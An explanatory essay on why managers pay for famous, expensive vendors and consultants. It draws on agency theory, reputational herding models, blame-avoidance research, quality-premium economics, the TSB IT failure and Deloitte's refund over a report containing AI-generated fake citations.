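# Blame and accountability in corporate decisions: why executives buy expensive vendors, and whether AI advice would change who decides

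## How a manager's own risks enter a company's choices

Companies often buy software, consulting or other services from a famous, expensive vendor when a cheaper one might have served them as well. One main explanation is that the expensive choice protects the manager who makes it, because few people will fault a manager for picking the market leader, even if the project fails. The other is that the expensive vendor is worth the money. AI systems can now do much of the analysis behind such a purchase, and people disagree about whether that changes who decides and who takes the blame.

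All of this starts from a plain fact about companies: the person who chooses is seldom the person who pays.

### Owners and managers

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies manage other people's money, and so will not watch it as anxiously as partners watch their own. The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) opened *Theory of the Firm* with Smith's complaint and turned it into a general theory. In an agency relationship, one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to act on its behalf and hands over some of the power to decide. The principal–agent problem is that if both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes choose what suits the agent rather than the principal.

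Shareholders and top executives are the usual example of the agency problem, but Jensen and Meckling stressed that it exists at every level of management. A chief executive is an agent of the shareholders and a principal to the head of IT. Jensen and Meckling left the lower levels out of their analysis because duties there are more varied and contracts seldom specify them. Managers at those levels make many vendor purchases.

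The problem costs money in three ways. The principal spends on monitoring, which includes budget limits and operating rules as well as watching the agent. The agent may spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing good conduct. Some gap still remains between the agent's choices and the best ones for the principal, which Jensen and Meckling called the residual loss. They thought it was generally impossible to remove the problem for free.

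*The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) sorts two centuries of ideas about what managers want that owners do not into four kinds: too little effort, perquisites (comforts and prestige at the owners' expense), growth for its own sake, and diversion of the company's wealth. Choosing a costly vendor for one's own safety is closest to a perquisite, because the company pays for something of private value to the manager, in this case protection. Jensen and Meckling's list of perquisites included a computer larger than the firm needed. The economist Alfred Marshall noted in 1919 that a sole proprietor may buy such a thing with a clear conscience, because the proprietor also pays for it.

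Owners cannot simply forbid managers from letting their own risks influence company decisions, for the same reason that insurers charge a deductible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a plain-language account of the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström that year's economics prize, traces the difficulty to two conditions: the principal and the agent have conflicting interests, and the principal cannot observe everything the agent does. Neither condition would cause the problem alone. A manager who picks the famous vendor out of fear signs the same contract and files much the same memo as one who picks it after honest analysis, and the owners see only the paperwork.

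### Blame, accountability, responsibility and liability

People use these four words almost interchangeably, but a manager can hand one of the things they describe to a supplier and keep the other three. A British bank's IT failure shows all four.

In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its services to a new IT platform. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent Sabadell, had designed and built it. The platform began to fail almost at once, affecting all 550 branches, and TSB did not return to normal until December. Five years later Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks for safety and soundness, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. Its *Final Notice* (2023) sets out who had which duties.

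*Responsibility* is the duty to do a piece of work or to see that others do it. A company can split it and contract it out. SABIS and its suppliers were responsible for testing the platform, while Abarca was responsible for managing the relationship with SABIS.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can reward or punish the decider. Abarca had to tell TSB's board whether the supplier, SABIS, was ready. SABIS had given him a letter, dated 5 April 2018, that expressed confidence in the platform. In the memorandum recommending that the bank go ahead, he wrote that he was satisfied with the letter but did not explain why, and the letter was not in the board's papers. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the letter consisted partly of good intentions and expectations, and that he had relied on it too heavily. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner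 of the risk that the migration would destabilise the bank. Similarly, the *owner of a decision* is the named person who must answer for it, whoever did the analysis.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines to two regulators and £32.7 million in redress to customers. Abarca personally paid £81,620, and would have paid £116,600 if he had not settled early.

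*Blame* is the penalty, in reputation, career or money, that other people impose on a person for a bad outcome. It can overlap with liability, as in a fine, but it doesn't require a law. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Abarca by name in its news release, which any future employer can read. Blame can also fall on someone who showed caution. The regulator fined Abarca even though it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from its first date in November 2017.

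The case shows that TSB could contract out the building and the testing, but Abarca still had to answer for them. It doesn't help explain why companies choose famous vendors, since SABIS was a sister company. The regulator's wording is also looser than the definitions above, calling Abarca "accountable" for some tasks and "responsible" for others without an obvious rule.

### "Nobody ever got fired for buying IBM"

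The popular version of the protection theory is a saying about IBM, for decades the dominant computer maker. The saying's origin is less clear than its meaning, which is that a buyer who picks the industry leader is safe regardless of the product's price or performance.

Barry Popik's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM/Microsoft/gold* is the best collection of the saying's early uses. Its oldest printed example, from the trade magazine *Mini-Micro Systems* in the first half of 1978, already presents the saying as conventional wisdom. In 1985 a Dallas newspaper called it a 20-year-old adage, which would date it to the mid-1960s, but Popik lists no printed examples from those years.

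Nobody seems to know who coined the saying "No one ever got fired for buying IBM". According to IP Glossary's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM [computers]*, IBM's salesmen allegedly used it in the 1960s and 1970s on customers tempted by rivals such as Control Data or Digital Equipment. IBM apparently never advertised with it, though one of its slogans, about selling "a good night's sleep", came close. The Jakarta Post's *Nobody ever got fired for buying from IBM* (2017) also places the saying among computer salespeople, but a decade later. Some people credit Thomas J. Watson, who built the company. In *In memorium*, a post to a mailing list on computing history, Horsfall (2018) reported finding no hard evidence for that, and Watson died in 1956, 22 years before the saying's first known appearance in print in 1978.

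People have since applied the line to other products. Popik gives examples about investment banks, Microsoft in 1995 and gold in the 2008 financial crisis, so buyers evidently recognise the situation well beyond computers.

The saying is weak evidence, though, because it isn't based on a count of dismissals and salesmen had an obvious reason to repeat it. It also fits both explanations of expensive purchases. In SMB IT Journal's *No One Ever Got Fired For Buying…*, a writer who first heard the saying in the IT trade of the 1980s argues that it can be true only in a firm that judges the brand and ignores the merits of the decision, but concedes that "safe" vendors often earned their reputation with good products. The Jakarta Post attributes IBM's success to selling complete solutions where others sold separate machines, which a sensible buyer might well pay extra for.

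### Two vendors

The protection theory depends on lopsided payoffs. One manager quoted in Farnam Street's *Defensive Decision Making* admitted that a choice "wasn't the best decision we could make" but was the most defensible. If she had picked the better option and it had succeeded, she would have gained almost nothing, since her firm expected success. If it had failed, she would have had to explain why she had left the usual path. She made a *defensive decision*, meaning she chose an option she thought second-best for the organisation because it protected her. The essay is commentary, and its payoffs are impressions. An example with invented numbers shows how little it takes for such payoffs to change a purchase.

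A company plans a project that is worth €20 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Vendor A is famous, charges €10 million and fails 10% of the time. Vendor B is unknown, charges €7 million and fails 15% of the time.

For the company, the expected gain is the chance of success times €20 million, minus the price:

- Vendor A: 0.90 × €20m − €10m = €8m
- Vendor B: 0.85 × €20m − €7m = €10m

A charges €3 million more than B for extra reliability worth €1 million (5% of €20 million), so B is the better buy by €2 million.

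The manager who makes the choice receives 0.1% of the expected net gain, perhaps through a bonus, and values the job at €400,000. That figure covers the pay the manager would lose if dismissed and the damage to their reputation with future employers. Economists call the wish to look able to future employers *career concerns*. If the project fails with A, the manager's superiors treat the failure as bad luck and dismiss the manager 10% of the time. If it fails with B, they question the choice of an unknown firm and dismiss the manager 50% of the time.

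| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's expected gain | €8m | €10m |
| Manager's 0.1% share | €8,000 | €10,000 |
| Chance that the project fails and the manager loses the job | 10% × 10% = 1% | 15% × 50% = 7.5% |
| Expected cost of losing the job | €4,000 | €30,000 |
| Manager's expected gain | €4,000 | −€20,000 |

So the manager buys A, and the company is €2 million worse off on average. Jensen and Meckling call this the residual loss. It can occur even if the manager is diligent, honest and right about the vendors. If A left the market, the manager's best choice for themselves would be to drop the project, and the company would forgo €10 million.

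In the example, the company loses the €10 million it paid if A fails, but only €7 million if B fails. Oddly, the manager is five times as likely to lose their job after B fails as after A fails.

The manager would switch to B if their share of the company's gain were more than 1.3%. Choosing B raises the manager's expected cost of losing the job from €4,000 to €30,000, and raises the company's expected gain by €2 million. The manager's share of that €2 million must therefore exceed the added €26,000, which is 1.3% of it. At exactly 1.3%, the manager's expected net gain is €100,000 with either vendor.

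That is thirteen times the share in the example. Ma and Shleifer note that the people who run major companies, unless they are founders or heirs, often own at most one or two percent of the equity. A chief executive at the top of that range might barely pass the test, but a head of IT or procurement almost certainly would not.

On paper, the company could fix this by raising the manager's share from 0.1% to 1.3%, which would cost about €120,000 in expected bonus and recover €2 million. But a manager with a 1.3% share who bought B and saw it fail would owe the company €91,000 and might also lose the job, even if the cause was only bad luck. Few employees would accept those terms. In general, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the harder it is to tell a manager's effort from noise, the less the manager's pay should depend on results. An employer can usually bear risk better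 than an employee can, so a real manager would probably lean towards A even more than the one in this example, who weighs only averages.

The other remedy is to change how superiors react to a failure. Of the €26,000 difference between the two vendors for the manager, €24,000 comes from the harsher treatment of a failure with B and only €2,000 from B's higher failure rate. If superiors dismissed the manager after 10% of failures with either vendor, a manager with a 0.1% share would expect to lose €4,000 whichever one they chose. Even slightly harsher treatment of a failure with the unknown vendor would then be enough to make the manager choose the famous one.

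An outsider would see only a large firm paying €10 million to a market leader, which could be the right decision. If B really failed more than 25% of the time, A would be the better buy for the company too, and a careful manager with no fear of losing their job would choose it.

The first question is why such purchases happen, and in particular how often managers are spending the company's money to protect themselves and how often the famous vendor is worth its price. The second is whether AI analysis would change these purchases. The manager in the example already knows that B is the better buy, so a more accurate analysis would change the purchase only if it also changed who makes the choice or what happens to that person when the project fails.

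## The view that expensive vendors are bought as protection from blame

The idea that a conventional choice protects the chooser is older than the saying about IBM. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes gave it as one reason why so few professional investors buy shares for what a business will earn over many years. He wrote that the "committees or boards or banks" that often manage the money see a long-term investor as eccentric and rash. They take his success as confirmation of his rashness, and they show little mercy if he does badly in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely. He concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

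Keynes offered this as worldly wisdom, without evidence, and it claims more than the protection theory needs, since the manager in the earlier example bought the famous vendor even though success with the unknown one would have paid slightly more. Keynes's committees also seem to judge badly, and it is unclear why they would keep doing so when it costs them money. Later economists showed that much the same thing can happen when the people judging are fair and reason correctly.

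In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, nobody, including the manager, knows how able the manager is. Employers infer ability from results and set pay to match, so this year's results affect the manager's pay for years, even without a bonus. Holmström concluded that career concerns can help or harm the company, depending on whether the choices that make a manager look able are also the ones that make money.

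Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputation in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Copying is rational for the managers but inefficient for society.

### Failing together and failing alone

*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out step by step the simplest version of the model, which fits a vendor purchase well. Suppose Maria and Tom run IT at two similar companies. Each must choose between a famous vendor and an unknown one, and Tom sees what Maria bought before he chooses. One vendor will turn out better for companies like theirs, and before anyone investigates, each is equally likely to be the better one.

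Half of all managers are able and half are weak. Able managers all notice the same facts, which point to the better vendor 80% of the time and mislead all of them the other 20%. Weak managers see only noise, so each of them might as well toss a coin. Neither Maria nor Tom knows which kind they are. They care only about how able they will look once everyone can see which vendor was better.

Suppose that observers take each choice to reveal what the chooser's own evidence favoured. On average, 400 such pairs of managers would turn out like this:

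| | Both right | Only Tom right | Only Tom wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both able (100 pairs) | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Only Tom able (100) | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Only Maria able (100) | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Neither able (100) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All 400 pairs | 185 | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Chance that Tom is able | 65% | 53% | 13% | 46% |

When Tom and Maria both fail, Tom is able in 30 of 65 cases (46%), but when he fails alone, he is able in only 10 of 75 (13%), even though his mistake is the same. Two able managers are right or wrong together, so if only one manager is wrong, they cannot both be able, and the one who was wrong is probably the weak one. A joint failure therefore looks more like bad luck than a failure alone does.

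Now suppose Maria has bought the famous vendor and Tom's evidence favours the unknown one. He has no reason to trust his evidence more than hers, so the two vendors are again equally likely to be the better choice. If he buys the unknown vendor, he will be either right alone or wrong alone, and observers will on average put his chance of being able at 33%, halfway between 53% and 13%. If he buys the famous vendor, he will be right or wrong along with Maria, and the average is about 56%, halfway between 65% and 46%. So Tom copies Maria. He would also copy her if she had bought the unknown vendor and his evidence favoured the famous one.

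These figures don't exactly support Keynes, because a manager who succeeds alone looks slightly better (53%) than one who fails along with others (46%). But Tom has to choose before he knows the outcome, and choosing differently from others lowers his figure by 22 percentage points on average.

Observers who understand Tom's position will realise that he would have copied Maria whatever his own evidence showed, so they learn nothing about him from his choice. Their estimate of him stays at 50% whether the vendor succeeds or fails. Maria went first and relied on her own evidence, so their estimate of her rises to 62% if the vendor succeeds and falls to 29% if it fails. A vendor therefore gives the best protection to managers who buy it after others have.

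Tom's company bears the cost because it doesn't benefit from what he learned. Together, the two managers' evidence favors neither vendor, so the cheaper one is the better buy. At the prices in the earlier example, the company would pay €10 million instead of €7 million for a vendor that is no more likely than its rival to be better.

The assumption that able managers all see the same facts is strong, and Scharfstein and Stein thought their result depended on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that in this simple model it matters only if the two options start out equally likely to be better. A famous vendor usually starts ahead. Suppose everyone gives it a 60% chance of being better, and able managers form their impressions independently. Maria buys it. Tom's contrary evidence cancels hers and leaves him at 60%. His rating then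 depends only on whether he was right: 62% if he was, 29% if he wasn't. Buying the famous vendor gives him an average rating of 48%, compared with 42% for the unknown one, so he copies her again. If the famous vendor had started above 65%, even Maria would have bought it whatever her evidence.

This version applies to more purchases, but it supports the protection theory less than it might seem to. An honest buyer who considered only likely performance would also choose the famous vendor. The company loses only when the famous vendor's better expected performance isn't worth its higher price. That can easily happen, because managers in the model improve their reputations by picking the vendor that performs better and gain nothing by saving money.

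Buyers may also copy one another for reasons unrelated to their careers. In statistical herding, people spending their own money follow earlier buyers because those buyers probably knew something. After enough purchases, the earlier choices outweigh anything a new buyer has found out, and from then on everyone copies. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that statistical herding and herding driven by career concerns can each occur without the other. A vendor's popularity is therefore poor evidence that its customers' managers feared blame.

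Herding for reputation should also be weaker where companies have different needs, so the model fits payroll software better than a system built for one factory. If what suits Maria's company is unrelated to what suits Tom's, he can't learn anything from her choice. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that he would then copy her only if able managers tended to be wrong together even about unrelated problems, and they saw no clear reason to expect that.

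Top executives may defer to investors' opinions even when they have no predecessor to copy. In *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, Brandenburger and Polak showed that managers who care about the current share price may act on investors' views of what the company should do instead of their own better information. Investors' prejudice can survive even when many well-informed firms face the same decision. Brandenburger and Polak also found that chasing the share price makes strictly worse use of information than herding among profit-maximising firms does. A chief executive who expects investors to welcome a famous consultancy's name on a restructuring plan is in a similar position.

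### Consultants as scapegoats

Tom is safe because he is one of many buyers. A consultancy can offer more direct protection, because it is an outsider whom others can blame by name. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) describe this use of consultants at the start of *C. Y. A*, a study of 950 managers in a German public administration, most of whom admitted to making a defensive decision in the past year. In their account, managers hire a consulting firm after they have already made up their minds, and the firm serves as the scapegoat if the plan fails. They call this a defensive decision because the organisation would do better to save the fee and have its managers stand up for their own choice.

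In *Power in Organizations* (1981), the organisation theorist Jeffrey Pfeffer made the related point that one side in an internal dispute can use outside experts to add weight to what it already wants. In a hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament asked a witness whether government buyers lean towards firms like McKinsey because nobody can blame them for choosing such a reputable name. The question suggests that the suspicion is common, but it isn't evidence that buyers act this way.

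Artinger and colleagues also distinguish defensive decisions from ordinary caution. A fund manager who thought shares were overvalued before the 2008 financial crisis, but bought them because everyone else was buying, was acting defensively while taking a large risk with clients' money. Similarly, managers can protect themselves by committing the company to a large, risky IT project if the supplier is well known enough.

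Consultants can absorb blame for failure, as in Artinger and colleagues' account, and also resentment of a decision that may work well, such as closing a plant. Some sellers openly offer to absorb the resentment. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes the McShane Group, which supplied temporary executives to companies in trouble. The firm explained on its website that an interim executive could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent successor would arrive "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor".

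Bartling and Fischbacher found in an experiment that people who hand over an unfair decision escape most of the punishment for it. They trace the idea of delegating to avoid blame to Machiavelli, who advised princes to delegate unpopular measures and keep the popular ones for themselves. They also cite the economist Roland Vaubel, who argued in 1986 that governments use the International Monetary Fund this way, evading responsibility for harsh policies by borrowing on terms that require them.

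An interim executive takes the decisions, whereas a consultant usually only advises. The client still has to sign, just as Carlos Abarca still had to answer to TSB's board after he had the supplier's letter. Bartling and Fischbacher nevertheless count consultants among the possible blame-takers, because consultants' advice often leads directly to unpopular decisions. They present blame shifting as an addition to the usual reasons for hiring outsiders, such as expertise and extra staff.

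The consulting industry's growth also does not show whether clients hire consultants as protection from blame. Avakian and Clark (2012), in *Management Consulting*, cite the historian Christopher McKenna's figures of one consultant for every hundred managers in 1965 and one for every thirteen in 1995. They write that clients' decisions may call for specialist expertise, new knowledge and external legitimation, meaning an outsider's endorsement. Demand for any of the three would produce the same growth.

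Clients sometimes blame their consultants. Figgie International, an American manufacturer, paid consultants more than $50 million to help make it "world-class". Between 1989 and 1994 its sales fell from $1.3 billion to $319 million. Figgie sued its two lead consultancies, which settled out of court without admitting fault. Avakian and Clark take the case from a critical book by two journalists about assignments that went badly enough to reach the courts, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. They do not say whether blaming the consultants helped the executives who had hired them.

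The scapegoat account can be true of many purchases, but not of nearly all of them. If everyone knew that managers hired consultants only for cover, boards would give no weight to a report that endorsed the chief executive's plan, and the report would protect no one. The cover can last only if boards cannot tell a bought endorsement from honest advice, and that requires a fair number of consultants to give honest and useful advice. A consultancy can therefore protect some clients from blame only if others hire it for good reasons.

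### Why blame weighs more than credit

In the herding model, the managers' audience is unbiased and draws correct inferences. Political scientists have a different explanation, in which the audience reacts more strongly to bad news than to good. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, meaning they are more sensitive to losses than to gains. A policy that takes €100 million from one group and gives it to another may look neutral in the budget, but the politician behind it loses votes.

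Weaver listed several strategies that follow from this. Politicians keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the buck, and jump on the bandwagon when a position becomes popular. The last three have close parallels in purchasing. A manager can hire a consultancy as a scapegoat, pass the buck by leaving the choice to a committee or a supplier, or jump on the bandwagon by buying from the market leader. But Weaver was writing about politicians who answer to voters, while a manager answers to a few superiors who may know the work well.

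Some evidence suggests that superiors in government behave as Weaver's voters do. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance. A manager with such superiors has little to gain from an excellent purchase. A private company can correct for this by paying for good results, but the earlier example showed that the payment would have to be large.

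Avoiding blame does not always work, however. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) showed people different accounts of how a political executive had responded to a crisis, and found that taking responsibility could be politically better than deflecting it. Managers may therefore overestimate how much a scapegoat would help them. But the study tested what leaders say after a crisis, whereas a buyer chooses a vendor before anyone knows whether there will be a crisis. A manager can buy the famous product as protection from blame and still accept responsibility if it fails.

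### Managers who want to stand out

The main theoretical objection is that career concerns can also push managers to defy the consensus. If only people with good judgement can risk defying it, doing so makes a manager look good. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) analyses decision makers who care about their reputation and finds that they contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often. Some choose not to consult anyone even when advice is free. Advisers who want only a good outcome anticipate this and distort their recommendations, so the decision maker also gets worse advice. Levy's earlier working paper, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (2000), reached similar results without assuming that the decision maker and the adviser compete for pay or for a future job.

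An executive of this kind would not hire McKinsey for protection from blame, and might refuse to hire it at all or hire it and then overrule its advice. In 1996, Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole added career stage to the argument. In their model, managers who want to look like fast learners exaggerate their own information early in their careers. Later they become too conservative, because changing course would suggest that their earlier choices were wrong. For example, a new head of IT might replace a good vendor and then, ten years later, defend the replacement long after it had become outdated.

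The herding model can account for both tendencies, depending on how much managers know about their own ability. Tom copied Maria partly because he had no idea whether he was able. If he instead has some private hint, such as a record of good calls that observers cannot see, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas give two thresholds for the case in which neither vendor is favored at the start. If able managers form their impressions independently, Tom will break with Maria once he privately puts his chance of being able above 55%. If able managers all see the same facts, so that failing alone looks especially bad, the threshold is 67%. Between those figures, he copies her only because they would share the blame.

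Once confident managers start rejecting the obvious vendor, doing so becomes a sign of confidence, and some less confident managers copy them. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding". Like herding, it hurts companies, because some managers now reject the obvious vendor without a good reason.

*Do forecasters really care about consensus?* reports evidence of antiherding. It uses an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts that controlled what participants knew about the consensus, and the firms showed a significant tendency to move away from it. But inflation forecasts differ from vendor purchases, because probably nobody loses their job over a bad forecast in a survey, so standing out carries little risk. The evidence from forecasting is also mixed. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention findings that security analysts' errors are correlated, which is what herding would produce.

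Which tendency is stronger should depend mostly on what a manager can gain by being right alone. In a routine purchase, such as accounting software, the gain is close to nothing, but a failure can stop the company from paying its staff. Herding should be stronger there, especially if the earlier buyers were admired companies. In one of their models, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that managers are more likely to follow the person ahead of them when that person has a better reputation, and when able and weak managers don't differ much in skill.

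The incentive to make the safe choice is weaker for a new chief executive hired to change the company's direction, who gains little by doing what any predecessor would have done. It is also weaker for a young manager competing with many rivals for one promotion, because a safe choice that they all make will not set anyone apart. The theory predicts that these people will reject the famous vendor or ignore its advice.

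A famous partner also takes some of the credit. *Shadows and shields*, a study of US hedge funds, found that when a lesser-known manager ran a fund with a star, failure hurt the lesser-known manager's professional standing less, but success also helped it less. A buyer who hires a celebrated consultancy probably faces a similar tradeoff. It appeals to managers who expect little credit anyway and have a job to lose, which describes many of the people who sign vendor contracts.

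## The view that expensive vendors are worth their price

Even an owner who answers to nobody can have good reasons to pay a famous vendor €10 million when an unknown one charges €7 million. In the earlier example, the manager knew that vendor A failed 10% of the time and vendor B 15%. Real buyers seldom know failure rates before they sign, and the main economic argument for paying more is based on this lack of information.

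### A premium as a guarantee

Suppose a buyer can't tell careful work from careless work until after paying, and going to court over the difference would cost too much. A vendor can then promise careful work, deliver careless work and keep the savings. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argues that a price well above cost can stop even a vendor that cares only about money from doing this, because the vendor would lose the extra profit on all future sales if customers found out and left.

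Call the extra profit π a year and the interest rate r. The right to receive π every year for ever is worth π/r today. If cheating brings a one-off gain of G, the vendor stays honest as long as

π/r ≥ G

If cheating saves €1 million and the interest rate is 10%, the premium must be at least €100,000 a year to deter cheating, because €100,000 ÷ 0.10 = €1 million. A vendor earning a premium of only €60,000 a year would risk losing €600,000 to gain €1 million, so it would cheat.

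A vendor that sells at cost loses nothing when its customers leave, so Klein and Leffler concluded that it will always cheat, even if every buyer hears about it at once. Buyers expect this and pay only for the minimum quality they can verify, so careful work disappears from the market even though buyers would pay for it. A higher price gives the vendor something to lose, but it also increases the temptation to cheat, because the vendor still collects the premium in the year it cheats. Klein and Leffler showed that this temptation is rarely strong enough. At an interest rate of 5%, the vendor would have to increase its output by more than 20 times its honest sales for cheating to be more profitable.

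The earlier example held the failure rates fixed regardless of price. If A's premium keeps its failure rate at 10%, a buyer who bargains A down to €7 million should expect a higher rate. If B sells at cost, a buyer has reason to doubt that its failure rate is only 15%.

The idea is old. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths, physicians and lawyers earn more because clients have to trust them with gold, health and reputation. Klein and Leffler also offer an explanation for conspicuous spending. A buyer who doesn't know a vendor's costs can't tell whether the price includes a premium. As *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* summarises their argument, money sunk into things like advertising signals how large the premium is. On this reading, a consultancy's expensive offices help clients by showing how much it has to lose.

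The premium depends heavily on whether buyers find out about cheating and leave. If the chance that anyone notices is only one in four, the premium in the example rises from €100,000 to €400,000 a year. If buyers never talk to each other and each buys once every five years, the vendor risks only the cheated client's future business, and that client would have to pay a premium of about €610,000 on every purchase. Klein and Leffler noted that word spreads more easily about a large firm, because a buyer's acquaintances have probably bought from it too. Buyers therefore have a reason to value a vendor's fame that has nothing to do with blame.

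However, MacLeod's review of research on contracts that can't specify everything in advance found that repeat purchases at a premium are generally not the most efficient way to get good work. Paying for performance or improving the law often works better. A company buying a warehouse system could pay a cheap vendor partly according to how many orders the system handles, but this is much harder to do with strategy advice.

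### Checking, support and the right to sue

Taylor and Wiggins (1997) compared two ways manufacturers buy from suppliers. In the American system, many suppliers bid for large orders, and the buyer inspects each delivery and may reject it. In the Japanese system, the buyer places small orders with a few long-term suppliers and doesn't inspect the deliveries. The practices in each system make sense together. A bank's new IT platform fits neither system, since it is a large, one-off order that the bank can't fully inspect. The bank may never buy another platform from the same vendor, but if the vendor's other customers would hear about a failure, the risk of losing their business can encourage good work, as a long relationship would.

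The case for paying more is strongest when a failure does damage beyond the project. In the earlier example, a failed project was worth nothing. Suppose it also costs the company €40 million in fines, compensation and lost customers, which brings the total loss to €60 million. A's lower failure rate then saves 5% of that, or €3 million, which equals the difference in price. If the additional costs exceed €40 million, A is the better buy for the company. TSB paid about £81 million in fines and redress, so costs this high are realistic for a bank, but not for a canteen-booking system.

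A small vendor may also go out of business. If it has a 5% chance of closing each year, it has about a 40% chance of closing within ten years. If the customer would then have to spend €5 million on a replacement, the expected cost is about €2 million, which equals B's whole advantage in the example.

A vendor may also give an *indemnity*, a promise to cover certain losses that the buyer suffers. Its value depends on whether the vendor can pay. If A promises to refund its €10 million fee after a failure, a 10% chance of failure makes the promise worth €1 million. The same promise from B, with a €7 million fee and a 15% chance of failure, would be worth €1.05 million if B could always pay, but only about half that if B would be insolvent in half of those cases. A large vendor has assets worth suing for, but it also has lawyers who limit what a client can claim, so how much of the premium for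 a famous name the indemnity justifies depends on the contract.

Compatibility is another good reason to keep to one vendor. In 2006, wiring that Airbus had assembled in Hamburg didn't fit the A380s it was building in Toulouse, because the two sites had used incompatible design software. *Decentralization Versus Centralization in IT Governance*, in Communications of the ACM, puts the loss at $6.1 billion and the delay at two years. The article also reports a study of about 3,000 American manufacturers in 1998. Firms whose plants had to coordinate production were much less likely to let local managers buy their own IT, while plants with unusual needs often chose for themselves. Compatibility can therefore justify a single vendor for some purchases, though not necessarily the most famous one.

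### What an endorsement is worth to the company

A consultant's report can be worth its fee even if it contains nothing new to the managers. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) includes validating decisions that managers have already made among the things consultants may do for clients. This validation may get the company to take a step it otherwise wouldn't have taken, or reduce the conflict over a step it had to take anyway. Artinger and colleagues described much the same behaviour as hiring a scapegoat, but the two accounts differ on whether the company gains.

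Suppose two division heads disagree about which of their plants to close, and every month of delay costs €500,000. Left alone, they will argue for six months, which costs €3 million. A consultancy charges €1 million and settles the matter in two months, for a total of €2 million including the delay. The company is €1 million better off even if the consultancy recommends the plant the chief executive already had in mind. An unknown firm might do the same analysis for €200,000, but if the losing division head refuses to accept its verdict, the argument continues. Part of the consultancy's fee therefore pays for a reputation that both sides will accept. Company law in many countries also lets directors rely in good faith on expert advice.

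Consultants' accounts of their own work suggest, indirectly, that disputes of this kind are common. Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 37 current and former consultants, most of them senior. When asked what most often leads a client to hire them, 59% named redesigning the organisation, 41% cost reduction and 34% integrating two companies after a merger. People inside a company lose jobs and budgets over such decisions, so outside backing is probably useful there. But 56% named growth strategy, where conflict is less obvious. Consultants also have little reason to say that a client only wanted approval. The McShane Group was more direct about what it sold, offering interim executives who would take the staff's resentment with them when they left. A company does benefit if its staff don't resent the next chief executive.

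Klein and Leffler's guarantee works badly for endorsements, however, because it gives the vendor a reason to please whoever awards the next contract. If that person is a manager who wants approval for a plan, the consultancy protects its future income by approving it. Shareholders might prefer a consultancy that sometimes rejects plans, but they don't do the hiring. A board can reduce the problem by hiring the adviser itself.

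### The Deloitte refund

Few advisers have more reputation to lose than Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting firms. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired it to check whether the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited sources that don't exist. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) lists a dozen references to two invented works attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, two references to an invented report attributed to a Swedish professor, and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte's report gave paragraph numbers for the quotation, which the judgment doesn't contain.

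Deloitte explained what happened in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

An outsider found the errors partly by luck. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, reports that Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a book credited to Crawford, a professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Few clients have such a reader, so the chance of detection, which Klein and Leffler's argument relies on, may be low for this kind of work.

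In letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the department wrote in September that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors, although Deloitte had told the Department of Finance otherwise. It asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back because that payment was for a report of professional quality and because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid it, about 22% of the contract, and kept roughly A$342,000. The Greens demanded a full refund in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), without success.

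Deloitte also checked and reissued the report under the direction of its chief risk officer. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the Australian chief executive admitted that staff had not followed appropriate review processes. Deloitte and the department both stood by the report's findings. Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. His objection may go too far, since the department had approved AI for the code analysis and Deloitte traced the invented citations to later, separate uses of AI.

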